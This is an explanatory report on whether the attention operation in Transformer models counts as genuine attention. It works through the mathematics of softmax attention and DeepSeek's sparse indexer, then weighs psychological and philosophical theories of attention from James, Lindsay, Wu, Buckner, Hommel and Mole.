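# Whether attention in Transformer models is real attention or only a weighting of inputs

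## How the attention operation works and what the dispute is about

A Transformer is an artificial neural network that processes sequences, such as the words of a text, by mixing information between their parts. Transformers underlie large language models, and engineers also use them for images and robotics. The mixing step is called "attention". For each position in the sequence, the network computes how much every available position should contribute, then adds their contents together in those proportions.

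Psychologists use the same word for what people do when they follow one voice at a noisy party or look for a friend in a crowd. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether the computation and this psychological capacity have more in common than a name. In this report, "attention operation" means the computation and "attention" means the psychological capacity.

### Where the name came from

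The attention operation was first developed to fix a problem in machine translation. Neural translation systems around 2014 had an encoder, which processed the source sentence word by word, and a decoder, which produced the translation. The encoder passed the decoder a single vector, a list of numbers whose length was the same regardless of the sentence's length. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio conjectured that this vector was a bottleneck. Their model kept a separate vector for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, it scored all of these vectors for relevance, turned the scores into weights that add up to one, multiplied each vector by its weight, and added the results.

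They called this a soft search and named the model RNNsearch, after the recurrent neural networks (RNNs) inside it, which process a sequence one step at a time. With training sentences of up to 50 words, RNNsearch scored 26.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches human reference translations, while the single-vector design scored 17.82. The improvement was clearest on long sentences, as the bottleneck conjecture predicts.

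The word "attention" appears in only one short passage of their article, on the decoder, where they write that, "intuitively", the weighting "implements a mechanism of attention". In an account that the newsletter Turing Post reproduces, Bahdanau says that Bengio added the word in one of the last revisions of the draft. Bahdanau had been thinking of English exercises at school, in which a pupil looks back and forth between the source text and the translation. Bengio told Turing Post that he also had in mind human translators, who concentrate on one word or a few words at a time, and that he knew of earlier computer vision research on attending to different parts of an image. He described the shares as "a total budget of attention" that the network can split across locations.

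So the word "attention" comes from an analogy with what a translator does with a page. The team offered no theory of attention and did not compare the model with one, and Bahdanau denies that earlier cognitive science papers influenced the mechanism. Jürgen Schmidhuber had described related arithmetic in the early 1990s under a more technical name, "fast weight programmers". In these, one network adjusts the connections of another while a sequence is being processed, and in 2021 researchers showed that they are equivalent to a simplified, linear form of the attention operation. (Schmidhuber also claims to have coined "attention", but Turing Post concludes that he did not.) Fewer people would have asked whether these networks attend to anything if the field had kept the more technical name, but the question would have been the same.

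Three years after RNNsearch, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. This translation model has no recurrent networks, and only the attention operation carries information between positions. They define an "attention function" without reference to psychology, as a mapping from a query and a set of key-value pairs to an output, all of which are vectors. Psychological language returns in the appendix, which shows what individual components of a trained model do. Several link the word "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete its phrase. Two others give sharply concentrated weights for the word "its", and Vaswani and colleagues describe them as "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", which means working out what a pronoun refers to.

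Millière (2025), in *Transformers*, calls "attention" a "potentially misleading" label because cognitive science did not directly inspire the architecture. This is fair as history of the architecture, although Bengio's recollection shows that the word itself did come from thinking about human minds. Neither fact does much to settle whether the operation is real attention, because a name can be right or wrong however carefully engineers chose it.

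### The operation step by step

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words (in a model for images, small patches). It turns each token into a vector, 512 numbers long in the original Transformer, and each layer of the network changes this vector. Attention computes a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the model also needs information about each token's position. Vaswani and colleagues provided it by adding a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector.

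The attention operation then computes three more vectors from each token's vector by multiplying it by three matrices. The query encodes what kind of content is relevant at this position. The key is what queries are compared with. The value is the content that the position passes on if the comparison gives a high score. Explanations of this step use a lot of mental vocabulary. For example, Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, describe the Transformer as "asking questions" with its queries and "looking up answers" in its keys. This description is adequate as an illustration but not as evidence, since the steps themselves are multiplication, addition, exponentials and division.

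With all the queries stacked into a matrix Q, the keys into K and the values into V, the whole operation fits on one line:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V

The product QKᵀ is a table of scores, one for each pair of positions. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. d_k is the number of entries in a key, 64 in the original model. Softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials in that row, so that every weight lies between 0 and 1 and the row adds up to 1. Multiplying the weights by V gives a weighted average of the values for each position.

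The scores are divided by √d_k to stop them growing with d_k, the number of entries in each query and key. If those entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d_k. Large scores push softmax towards giving nearly all the weight to one position, and its output then barely changes when the scores are adjusted slightly. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this hindered the training of unscaled versions.

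For example, suppose there are three tokens with keys of length 4, so that √d_k is 2, and the current token's query is (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product | Scaled score | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

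The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or about (0.76, 0.33). Without the scaling, the scores would be 4, 2 and 0, and the weights would be much more uneven, at 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

The third token matches the query worst but still supplies 9 per cent of the mix. The weighting is deliberately soft because the network is trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's numbers in whatever direction reduces its errors. This method requires an output that varies smoothly, which an all-or-nothing choice of one token would not produce.

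Models that generate text also need a causal mask. When such a model predicts the next token, it must not use tokens that come later, so the mask sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those tokens get zero weight. If token 3 in the table came after the current position, the other two would have weights of 0.73 and 0.27. In this standard design, only the mask excludes a token completely, and it does so by position, regardless of the token's content.

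An attention head consists of one set of query, key and value matrices. The original Transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, joined their outputs end to end, and multiplied the result by one more matrix. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head has to average over everything that might be relevant, which blurs different relations between words. A one-head version of their translator scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, though too many heads also lowered quality. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The heads and the feed-forward network together form a layer, and the original model stacked six layers in its encoder and six in its decoder. Most of today's language models keep only a decoder. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them as a single causal stack that predicts each token from the ones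 before it.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) trace how a model continues the words "Michael Jordan plays". One attention head carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The feed-forward layers there combine the two names into a representation of the basketball player and retrieve associated facts, including his sport. Another head carries the result to the last position, where the model predicts "basketball". The attention weights reveal only part of this process, because the feed-forward layers transform the information that the heads move. *Attention*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, says the weights "show where a head reads, not what function it computes".

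The model runs once for each token of its answer. Each run, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a memory called the KV cache, where later passes can use their queries to access them.

### Learned parameters and attention weights

Engineers use "weights" both for the numbers that attention computes for each input and for the contents of the matrices. A sceptic might sum up the operation as "statistical weight allocation", but that phrase blurs the two.

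Those contents are the learned parameters. Training on a large body of text sets them, and they don't change while the model runs. Attention weights, such as the 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in the table, apply only to one query in one head on one input. Suppose a different word is at the current position, and the same matrices turn it into the query (2, −2, 0, 0). The dot products with the three keys are now 0, 0 and 4, the attention weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and the output is (0.89, 0.89). Token 3 now has the largest weight instead of the smallest, although no learned parameter has changed.

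"Statistical" reasonably describes how the parameters came about, since they distil regularities in the training text, but it fits the attention weights less well. Bahdanau and colleagues did offer one statistical reading, in which each attention weight is the probability that a given source word lines up with the word the model is about to produce, and the weighted sum is an expected value. But these probabilities apply to the sentence being processed and are not frequencies counted in a corpus. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a related point about the wider claim that language models only match patterns of word co-occurrence. They argue that knowing a model was trained to predict the next token reveals little about how the trained model does so.

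A Transformer computes its attention weights afresh for each input. Bengio writes that gradient descent lets the network "learn how to compute them", which is more exact than Zhao and colleagues' statement that the weights "are learned during the training phase". Zhao and colleagues also describe the allocation as entirely data-driven, running in one direction from low-level features to high-level ones. If training had fixed the weights, no instruction could redirect them, and the comparison with human attention would largely fail. But an instruction in the prompt is part of the input, so it can affect the weights. This does not show that a model attends. A sceptic can drop the word "statistical" and still object that the operation is only a weighted sum, however responsive its weights are.

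### What psychologists study under the name

William James gave the classic definition of attention in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He began by saying that everyone knows what attention is, then described it as the mind's taking possession, "in clear and vivid form", of one out of several possible objects or trains of thought. He added that it implies "withdrawal from some things in order to deal effectively with others". Six years later, the psychologist Karl Groos complained that there was no generally recognised answer to the question of what attention is, and a 2019 article by Hommel and colleagues is titled "No one knows what attention is".

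Researchers agree more about the experiments on attention than about its definition. Wu (2024) reviews the main experiments in *Attention*. In the dichotic listening task, which Cherry introduced in 1953, a person hears a different stream of speech in each ear and repeats one of them aloud. People can do this, but afterwards they can report little about the other stream beyond basic features such as its pitch. Donald Broadbent inferred in 1958 that the auditory system has a bottleneck, a limit on how much it can process, and that attention is the filter in front of it. Others put the filter later, after the brain has processed the meaning of both streams, partly because Moray found in 1959 that listeners sometimes notice their own name in the stream they are ignoring.

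Cueing experiments, which Michael Posner developed in the 1970s, measure the effect of directing attention in advance. A person looks at a fixed point while a cue, such as an arrow, indicates where a target is likely to appear. People respond better after a correct cue than after a neutral one, and worse after an incorrect cue. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, explains that such tasks are useful because the eyes do not move, so the input can stay identical while its processing changes.

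A goal or task directs top-down attention, as when a person follows an arrow because of the instructions. Bottom-up attention is captured by the stimulus itself, such as a loud bang. The two can conflict, as when people asked to look at one item in a display look first at a more conspicuous one. These two categories don't cover every case. Wu points out that targets that brought large rewards in the past continue to attract attention whatever the current task, and that fear has a separate influence on attention.

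It is not obvious where a Transformer fits in this scheme. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) suggests that one could interpret bottom-up attention as a variant of the attention operation with a smaller dynamic range. It treats top-down attention as working differently, with higher brain regions sending signals that modulate sensory areas. Zhao and colleagues find that biological and artificial attention are similar mainly in selecting information, and differ mainly in limited capacity, top-down pathways and intention.

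The importance of the difference in capacity depends on one's theory of attention. For Lindsay, attention is the flexible control of limited computational resources, so scarcity is part of the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Attention* describes theories that do not require scarcity, for example by explaining selection through the need to keep to one coherent course of action. Bengio's "budget" does not settle the question either, because it does not reflect a shortage of processing power. The shares add up to one because softmax divides by the total, and by then the model has already computed a score for every position that the mask lets through.

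Attention can be made up of simple processes and still be real. William James suggested that attending might consist entirely of two such processes, adjusting the sense organs and preparing for the object by imagining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a realist account that explains attention in unmysterious terms. Someone who denies that Transformers have real attention therefore needs to do more than point out that the attention operation is simple.

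### Three questions and three candidates

Wu's concept of attention has four parts: a subject, a mode of attending, a target, and a response that the attending is for. Much of the disagreement about Transformers comes from arguing about several of these parts at once, so it helps to separate three questions.

One question in the dispute is whether the attention operation selects in the way attention does. Selection alone is not enough, since photoreceptors in the retina select light of particular wavelengths and, as Wu observes, nobody counts that as attention. Wu proposes that selection is enough for attention when a subject mentally selects a target in order to perform a task. Rival theories set other conditions.

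Part of the dispute is whether the selection is about anything. People attend to things, such as a voice, a colour or a step in a proof. Philosophers call this property of being about or directed at something intentionality, a term that does not refer specifically to doing things on purpose. An attention weight of 0.67 relates two positions in a sequence. It might also be directed at the word in one of those positions, at whatever the word stands for, or at nothing.

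The dispute is partly about whether there is a subject who attends. Wu distinguishes the view that attention is a mechanism from the view that attention is something a subject does and a mechanism implements. On the second view, one could completely describe every attention head in a model without identifying a subject who attends.

The answers can diverge. A library catalogue is about books, and it does not attend to them.

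Each question can be asked about a single attention head, one pass through the network, or the model as it generates text. The worked example describes a single head almost completely. A head is more like a part of a brain than a person. Lindsay reports that a visual neuron typically fires 20 to 30 per cent faster when attention goes to the region of space it responds to, but it is the animal, not the neuron, that attends. One pass uses all the network's heads and layers to produce a single prediction. The results of early layers feed the queries of later ones, so an instruction such as "find the date" can in principle alter what later heads retrieve. To generate text, the model runs pass after pass, with its own earlier output as part of its input. Anything like keeping one's mind on a task over time would have to happen across many passes, since a single pass ends with one prediction.

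Philosophers dispute whether the generating model is a single thing. Beckmann and Butlin review what could count as a mind in a language model, including the abstract model, the hardware that runs it, and the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs on one conversation and is close to the generating model. Jonathan Birch rejects the virtual instance and considers only individual passes and physical implementations plausible as conscious subjects. He argues that successive passes share little beyond the transcript and the same abstract parameters, which is too little for anything with a mind to persist through them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the cached keys and values connect the passes far more richly than the transcript could. In Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, they count 64,000 separate links feeding the prediction at token 101, because 8 heads in each of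 80 layers reach back to 100 earlier positions.

The count is large, but it does not quite refute Birch's argument. The same model could recompute all those keys and values from the transcript, so in one sense the cache adds no information to it. Beckmann and Butlin do show that later passes use the results of earlier ones. Whether that is enough for a single subject depends on whether such a subject needs causal links between its successive states or some further kind of continuity. This question also has to be settled for any theory of attention that requires a subject.

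## Theories that define attention by what it does

A functional definition identifies something by the job it does. A heart pumps blood, and an artificial heart can do the same without any muscle. If attention is defined by its job, it doesn't matter that a Transformer consists of arithmetic, and one can look for a part of the model that does the job. The two jobs theorists have mostly proposed are rationing scarce processing and choosing what to act on. Rationing requires no subject. Wayne Wu's theory of choosing for action does include one, but one can examine the choosing before asking who does it.

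### Rationing a scarce resource

Lindsay defines attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. Under this definition, a resource must be limited and its distribution must change with circumstances. Some artificial networks clearly meet both conditions. Lindsay describes an image recogniser from 2014 that receives one small patch of a picture at a time in sharp detail, with coarser detail around it, and uses what it has gathered so far to pick the next location. This saves the network from processing the whole image, and Lindsay likens it to the way people move their eyes.

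A standard attention head usually meets the flexibility condition, because a different query produces different weights. But Lindsay cites work showing that the operation sometimes reduces to a convolution, an image-processing step that combines each point with its neighbours in fixed proportions. Scarcity is harder to find, because the head scores every permitted pair of tokens in parallel. A token that receives a weight of 0.01 goes through the same multiplications as one that receives 0.9.

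A head does have limited room in its output. In the three-token example, six numbers went in as values and two came out, and a head in the original Transformer produced 64 numbers whether it drew on five tokens or five hundred. Giving one token more of that room leaves less for the others. Lindsay makes a similar point about the recurrent translation models, in which the weighted sum was itself a bottleneck, though its contents could change from word to word. This limits what gets through, but it saves no processing.

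Lindsay concludes that attention in the Transformer has less in common with biological attention than attention in recurrent models did, partly because it has no obvious top-down component driven by what the decoder needs. This description fits the encoder of the 2017 translation model, which processed the source sentence before the decoder produced anything. The Transformer's attention serves more to encode each word well than to select among inputs when resources are limited. In psychology, it may most resemble priming, as when people recognise "doctor" faster after "hospital" than after "school".

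The comparison with priming fits a decoder-only model less well, because the instruction and the material share one sequence. A question that comes before a document can influence how the model encodes every word of the document. If the question comes afterwards, the causal mask prevents it from influencing those encodings, and it can only affect what later positions retrieve from them. Priming is therefore a fair comparison for some of what the model does, and a goal-driven search is a better one for the rest.

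### Sparse attention

The standard operation is expensive for long texts, since doubling the length quadruples the number of pairs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reduced this cost in a language model that *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes. A small component, the "lightning indexer", gives every preceding token a rough relevance score. The main attention operation then runs only on the K tokens with the highest scores. The score of an earlier token s for the current token t is

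I(t,s) = Σⱼ w(t,j) · ReLU(q(t,j) · k(s))

The indexer has several small heads of its own, numbered j. Each head computes a query q from the current token, and all the heads share one key k from the earlier token. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and w is the importance of each head, which also depends on the current token. *AttentionIndex* (2026) points out that these queries and keys are separate from those of the main operation.

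Suppose two indexer heads have weights w = 1 and w = 0.5. Token A has dot products of 3 and −2 with their queries, so its score is 3 + 0 = 3. Token B has 1 and 2, which gives 1 + 1 = 2, and token C has −1 and 1, which gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. If K is 2, the main operation processes A and B and ignores C. This affects the attention weights in the same way as a causal mask, except that the indexer excludes a token because of its content.

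In the set-up that *IndexCache* (2026) describes, K is 2,048, so with 100,000 tokens of preceding text, about 98 per cent of them contribute nothing to that layer's mix. This looks like the limit that the standard operation lacked. Examining everything briefly and then processing a few items more fully also resembles Broadbent's filter, which let only basic features of the ignored voice through. Lindsay allows the reasons for scarcity to vary from case to case, so the limit can count even though engineers imposed it to save money. The sparse model also does well on a test discussed in *Attention: A Descriptive Taxonomy* (2022), which defines attended processing as processing that recruits a larger share of cognitive power, whereas the standard operation gives every permitted token an equal share.

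The indexer still has to score every preceding token at every layer, so the model's first pass takes less computation but is not selective. *ADIndex* (2026) reports that the number of indexer comparisons for each new token grows in proportion to the length of the text. Methods such as the one in *AttentionIndex* avoid scoring every key, but they are judged by how many of the top K keys from an exhaustive search they recover, so the aim is still to match the full search.

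The limit also excludes nothing when a prompt has fewer than 2,048 tokens. Taken strictly, the resource account then implies that the same model attends when it summarises a long report but not when it summarises a short letter.

The development of DeepSeek-V3.2 is an even better test case. DeepSeek made the model by continuing to train an older one, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and sparse attention was the only change to the architecture. If scarcity makes the difference between attending and merely weighting, attention arrived with that update. But in the first phase of training, the indexer is trained to match the full attention weights, combined across heads, while the rest of the model stays fixed. It therefore learns to keep the tokens that the older design would have weighted heavily. The two models select largely the same tokens and differ mostly in how much computation they use. It seems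 more reasonable to conclude that scarcity was never the important part of the selection than that V3.2 attends and its predecessor did not.

The sparse design also changes which candidate looks best. An individual head does not control the scarce processing, because the indexer chooses one set of tokens for each query and layer, and the heads work within that set. The smallest unit that allocates this processing is a layer together with its indexer. One pass contains many such layers, and each makes a new selection at every position. A token that one layer drops can be selected again in the next, or its information can arrive through a neighbouring token that has already absorbed it. The pass as a whole therefore does not give its resources to any single set of tokens.

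The generating model has a different kind of limit, with or without an indexer. It produces one token per pass, so it cannot use the same token both to check a calculation and to move on to the next topic. Whether anything in the model controls how it uses its tokens is an empirical question about self-control that cannot be answered from the architecture alone.

There are now three candidates for the limited resource: processing, room in a head's output, and generated tokens. Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) recount in *No One Knows What Attention Is* that psychology's resource theories of the 1970s and 1980s also began with one resource and added more to explain unexpected findings, until they could no longer make systematic predictions. Wu points out in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that showing that attention uses a limited resource does not show that it is one, just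 as a car needs petrol but is not petrol.

Lindsay's definition avoids the simplest form of this objection because it identifies attention with control of the limited resource. But a definition can keep the idea of control without requiring that the resource be limited. In *Working Memory and Attention*, Oberauer (2019) describes a view on which attention selects and prioritises representations but does not explain why memory has a limited capacity. A standard attention head comes much closer to that description. The problem with defining attention this way is that a great many other things also select.

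### Selection for action

In *Attention as Selection for Action*, Wu gives the example of a machine that sorts gum balls by size, which selects without attending. He proposes that selection becomes attention when it serves a subject's action, and he derives the need for such selection from what he calls the Many-Many Problem.

If you have a football and a basketball in front of you, you can kick either ball with either leg. That makes four possible actions, and you can do only one at a time. To act, you have to link one of many inputs to one of many outputs. Mental actions raise the same problem. To recall the capital of Germany, you need to bring up what you know about Germany and not what you know about France. Even if you could process everything relevant to all four kicks at once, you would still have to settle on one, because the constraint comes from the legs and the balls. Wu's account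 therefore doesn't need limited processing capacity, which was hard to locate in a Transformer.

A language model faces a version of the problem when its prompt contains a letter and a recipe, and the instruction could be either to summarise or to translate. There are again four possible responses, and a useful answer must use the right text in the right way. The three candidates relate to this problem in quite different ways.

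By Wu's standard, a single attention head does too little to count as attending. Wu imagines a creature that is aware of several equally salient objects, and to which any new object briefly looks more vivid. He denies that this extra vividness is attention. Pressing on your eyeball can make one thing blurrier than another, and nobody would call that attending. To count as attention, the highlighting has to serve a purpose. A large attention weight is like the extra vividness because it makes one token count for more in a mix, and the head does nothing further with the mix.

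The head may still contribute to attention in a larger system. When you reach for a glass, part of your visual system selects the exact width at which your fingers must close, though your intention doesn't specify that width. Wu argues that you are still attending to it. If the selection belonged only to the subsystem, something other than your own perception would be guiding your hand. By the same reasoning, the model could be attending to what a head selects, provided that the model acts.

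One pass through the network comes closer to selecting a single output. It links the instruction to the relevant text, but it ends with a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding system then picks one, sometimes by a random draw. Only the generating model, including that final pick, gets from many inputs to one output.

The hard question is whether that output is an action. One reason to think so is that the gum-ball sorter sends a large ball down the same chute every time, while the model can respond to the same letter with a summary, a translation or a reply, depending on the instruction. A critic could answer that the instruction is part of the input, so the model too has a fixed mapping, from whole prompts to probabilities. But that objection would also rule out human action, because a person's current goals could be counted among the inputs in the same way.

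A stronger objection is that a model may not have the states that Wu's account involves. His inputs are perceptions, memories and other states that are about things, and in voluntary attention an intention causes the selection. The structure of the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model has either. Producing a single token is also a poor candidate for an action. Many tokens are fragments of words, and producing one is more like a small movement of the fingers than like picking up the glass. Summarising the letter is a better candidate, but it takes hundreds of passes. Wu's account allows for this, since he says that a wolf can be in one continuous state of attending to its prey while the details of the tracking change with the terrain. For a model to be in such a state, some goal would have to persist across its passes and keep shaping what they select.

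Aaron Henry doubts that the theory works even for people. In *Attention as Selection for Action: A Challenge*, he asks whether attention is an action or a reflex. If it is an action, it poses another Many-Many Problem, which requires a further act of attention, leading to an infinite regress. If it is a reflex, the agent seems to have no role in the selection. The attention operation in a Transformer would count as a reflex, since nobody thinks a head performs an action when it computes its weights. This avoids the regress, but anyone who defends Transformer attention still has to explain what the model contributes to the selection beyond the computations in its heads.

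Whether token production counts as action matters more on Wu's earlier theory than on his later one. In his earlier work, selection for action is both necessary and sufficient for attention, so a system that never acts does not attend to anything. In *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, Wu argues only that it is sufficient. On this version, showing that token production is not action would remove one argument that Transformers attend, but it would not show that they don't.

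### Buckner's Jamesian reading

Wu starts from the phrase in William James's definition of attention about withdrawing from some things in order to deal effectively with others. The philosopher Cameron Buckner also draws on James, but with a different aim. His book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023) defends a moderate empiricism on which minds have no innate ideas but have several innate, general-purpose faculties. Each of its later chapters pairs a faculty with a historical thinker and a kind of network. For example, Buckner pairs memory with the medieval philosopher Ibn Sina and imagination with David Hume. According to Rushing and Herrmann's (2025) review of the book, the chapter on attention discusses how specialised language-processing algorithms implement forms of what James described.

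This is a weaker claim than saying that a language model attends as a person does. In Buckner's architecture, human abilities depend on several mental faculties working together, and attention is only one of them. A model could implement some of what James meant by attention and still lack much of what normally accompanies it.

James's own text gives the claim some support. He thought attending might consist of two processes, adjusting the sense organs and preparing for an object by imagining it. A language model has no sense organs to adjust, but a query is a little like the second process because it specifies what would be relevant before it is compared with any key. Softmax also gives one token more weight only by giving others less, which is at least a partial withdrawal from them. On the other hand, James said that attention takes possession of one out of several objects, whereas an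 attention head nearly always gives some weight to every token available to it. He also considered the concentration of consciousness part of the essence of attention, and no description of queries and keys shows whether that occurs in a model.

Buckner also argues that sceptics tend to measure machines against an idealised human being and overlook how people actually perform. This warning applies to attention, since it would be unfair to require a model to focus deliberately when most human attention isn't deliberate. Wu points out that people make between one and three rapid eye movements a second, or roughly 61,000 to 184,000 in a waking day, and notice very few of them.

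Rushing and Herrmann admire the book but object that Buckner never states his theory of faculties precisely enough to derive predictions from it, which makes it hard to evaluate how the theory applies to AI systems. They also complain that the historical parallels stay at the level of "broad brushstrokes". Their main example is Ibn Sina's model of memory, which processes information in a hierarchy of increasingly abstract formats, an idea that machine learning researchers could have reached without him.

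The objection also applies to attention. The gum-ball sorter comes close to qualifying if implementing part of what James described only requires favouring some inputs over others for later use, but it isn't clear that any Transformer meets his whole description. Buckner's reading needs a principled threshold between these two standards, which is difficult to set without a more exact theory.

### If attention is not one thing

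Hommel and colleagues reject the assumption, shared by all these accounts, that there is something for a definition of attention to capture. They list the abilities that textbooks attribute to attention, including concentrating on one event, ignoring a location, binding features into objects, searching for a target, doing two tasks at once and staying alert for long periods. They think it very unlikely that one set of mechanisms produces them all, and they cite evidence that most of them can be separated from one another.

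They also accuse attention research of circular reasoning. Some theorists use "attention" for the bottleneck in human processing, while others use it for the means of coping with the bottleneck. Researchers may then explain a person's faster response to a flash by saying that the flash attracted attention, even though "attention" was only their word for the faster response. The psychologist Anderson (2021) similarly argues in *Stop Paying Attention to Attention* that treating attention as a thing gives the illusion of an explanation and distracts researchers from real causes. Explanations of Transformers can be circular in the same way. Saying that a model found a date because it attended to it explains nothing if the only evidence of attending is that the model found the date.

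Hommel and colleagues propose starting from mechanisms that scientists understand and working out which selective behaviour they produce. Their main example is the early vertebrate brain, which had one circuit for escaping from threats and another for approaching targets. An animal facing two threats can escape by averaging the two escape routes, but an animal that averages the directions of two pieces of food goes between them and misses both. Approach therefore requires one action to suppress the other, and Hommel and colleagues regard circuits that do this as precursors of what psychologists call selective attention.

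Applied to a Transformer, this account suggests that the choice of the next token is the step closest to attention, because it picks a winner, while the operation called attention averages. The comparison with animals is imperfect, because a mix of many numbers can preserve traces of several sources for later layers to separate, whereas an animal can't swim in two directions at once. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that the component engineers named "attention" is the one that performs the function of attention.

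Wu (2024) replies directly to this kind of scepticism in *We Know What Attention Is!*. He concedes that the things scientists commonly say about attention form an inconsistent theory when combined, but he finds their experiments consistent. Listeners who repeat one voice, viewers who search a display for a red letter and volunteers who memorise a list all select something in order to perform a task. Anyone who accepts these experiments as tests of attention has therefore accepted that selecting a target for a task is enough for attending to it. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2024) partly support this description of the field in *Common and Distinct Neural Mechanisms of Attention*, where they write that "attention" generally refers to the selective processing of sensory information to guide behaviour.

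The philosopher Denis Buehler disputes Wu's description of the science. His best-known example is the attentional blink, in which people who watch a rapid stream of items often miss a second target that follows soon after the first. Joo and colleagues found in 2009 that people do not miss the second target when it is a pair of arrays of circles and the task is to report which array has the larger average size. Buehler infers that people select the arrays for the task without attending to them. Wu answers that Joo and colleagues excluded only focused attention, and that attention can also spread over a whole group. Buehler also appeals to the N2pc, a brain signal that researchers often treat as a marker of attention. Wu replies that the N2pc can't serve as a general criterion because it is a difference between the two sides of the head, so it appears only when an experimenter puts the stimuli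 to the left and right.

Wu's reading of the study is convincing, but his defence makes the category of attention very broad. He deals with other counterexamples in a similar way. If you switch on the light in a familiar room without thinking about the switch, he suggests that your attention to it was automatic. If attention can be focused, distributed or automatic, almost any successful selection by a subject will count as attention. Whether a system attends then depends almost entirely on whether it is a subject, rather than on whether it selects.

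Wu's dispute with Hommel and colleagues is also narrower than their papers' titles suggest. Hommel and colleagues conclude that selectivity evolved to make goal-directed action efficient, which is close to Wu's view of what attention is for. The experiments can share a structure, as Wu argues, even if no single mechanism lies behind it, as his opponents argue. Other researchers take positions in between. For instance, *Attention as a Unitary Concept* relates about half of the current meanings of the word "attention" to selection. At a Vision Sciences Society symposium, Ruth Rosenholtz described banning the word from her laboratory for a year to rethink the subject, while Wu argued for a unified account.

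If the sceptics are right, the question of whether Transformers have real attention has no single answer. This is as much a problem for people who answer no as for people who answer yes, since they too must explain which of the many human capacities is the real one. It would be sensible to ask about each capacity separately. An attention head plainly gives some inputs more influence than others, but this does not show that anything in the model stays alert over a long task or divides its efforts between two tasks. Evidence for one of these capacities would not be evidence for another.

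### How far a functional definition can go

If attention is defined by what it does, a system can have it regardless of what the system is made of. Wu notes that researchers attribute spatial attention to bees, which have no neocortex, because bees can respond selectively to a location. If that is a good reason in the case of bees, a Transformer's lack of neurons is not a good reason to deny that it attends. Those who deny it would need to identify a function of attention that Transformers don't perform, or show that performing the function isn't enough for attention.

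Some definitions rule out attention in Transformers by stipulation. *What Is Attention?* (Yu, Krauzlis and colleagues, 2021) limits attention to "evolved brain processes" that help an animal choose its behaviour well. This definition may be sensible for neuroscientists deciding what to study, but it does not help settle the dispute about machines, because it would also exclude an artificial system that duplicated every function of a human brain.

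Definitions without such a restriction tend to cover too much. A laptop's operating system constantly reallocates processor time between programs as demand changes. This is flexible control of limited computational resources, but hardly anyone would say that the laptop attends to its email program. Sawant and Singh (2020), in *Understanding Attention*, suggest extending Lindsay's idea to resources of any kind, which would make it broader still by including irrigation systems and traffic lights. A defender could accept these cases as very simple attention, but then finding it in Transformers too would be unsurprising and would not bear on whether they attend as people do.

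Wu's theory excludes the laptop by requiring a subject, and this requirement limits what an experiment on a language model could show. Cherry's listening task could easily be adapted to text by interleaving two stories word by word and asking a model to repeat only one. If a human volunteer succeeded, the result would show attention to the chosen story, because the experimenter already assumes that the volunteer is a subject. The same result from a model would show that it selected the right words for the task, but not whether it is a subject that could attend to them.

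## Theories that define attention by who attends

Several philosophers hold that selection becomes attention only when a subject does it. They distinguish what a whole person or animal does (the personal level) from what its parts do (the sub-personal level). *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) illustrates this distinction with vision. Many arrangements of objects could produce the same pattern of light in the eye, so the early visual system has to infer which one is there, while the person who sees the objects infers nothing. In the same way, something inside a language model could select tokens without the model attending to them.

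Human brains have a sub-personal counterpart of attention weights. *Dissociations between spatial-attentional processes within parietal cortex* describes spatial attention as processes that distribute "attentional weights" over locations, and a "priority map" as the brain's layout of those weights. Finding weights inside a system is therefore no reason to deny that it attends, but it is not much of a reason to think that it does. *Terms of debate* (2024), a set of consensus definitions for research on visual distraction, defines attentional priority as the probability that a stimulus will receive attention relative to other stimuli. On that definition, priority comes before attention and does not guarantee it. An attention head has no further step in which attention could follow the weighting, because it only computes the weights and uses them to mix the values.

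### Mole's cognitive unison

Mole (2011), in *Attention Is Cognitive Unison*, compares attention to unison in an orchestra, which depends on how the players' performances fit together and is not a separate part that one of them plays. He distinguishes processes, such as combustion, from manners of doing something, such as haste, and classes attention as a manner. He also uses the example of paperweights. Sorting objects by material would not pick out the paperweights, because the same glass is used in other things. Similarly, sorting mental events by process does not pick out the attentive ones, because a process that contributes to attention on one occasion can occur without attention on another.

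If Mole is right, no one can show that a model attends by pointing to the attention operation. But sceptics also can't object that the brain has nothing quite like queries and keys, because attention wouldn't require any particular process.

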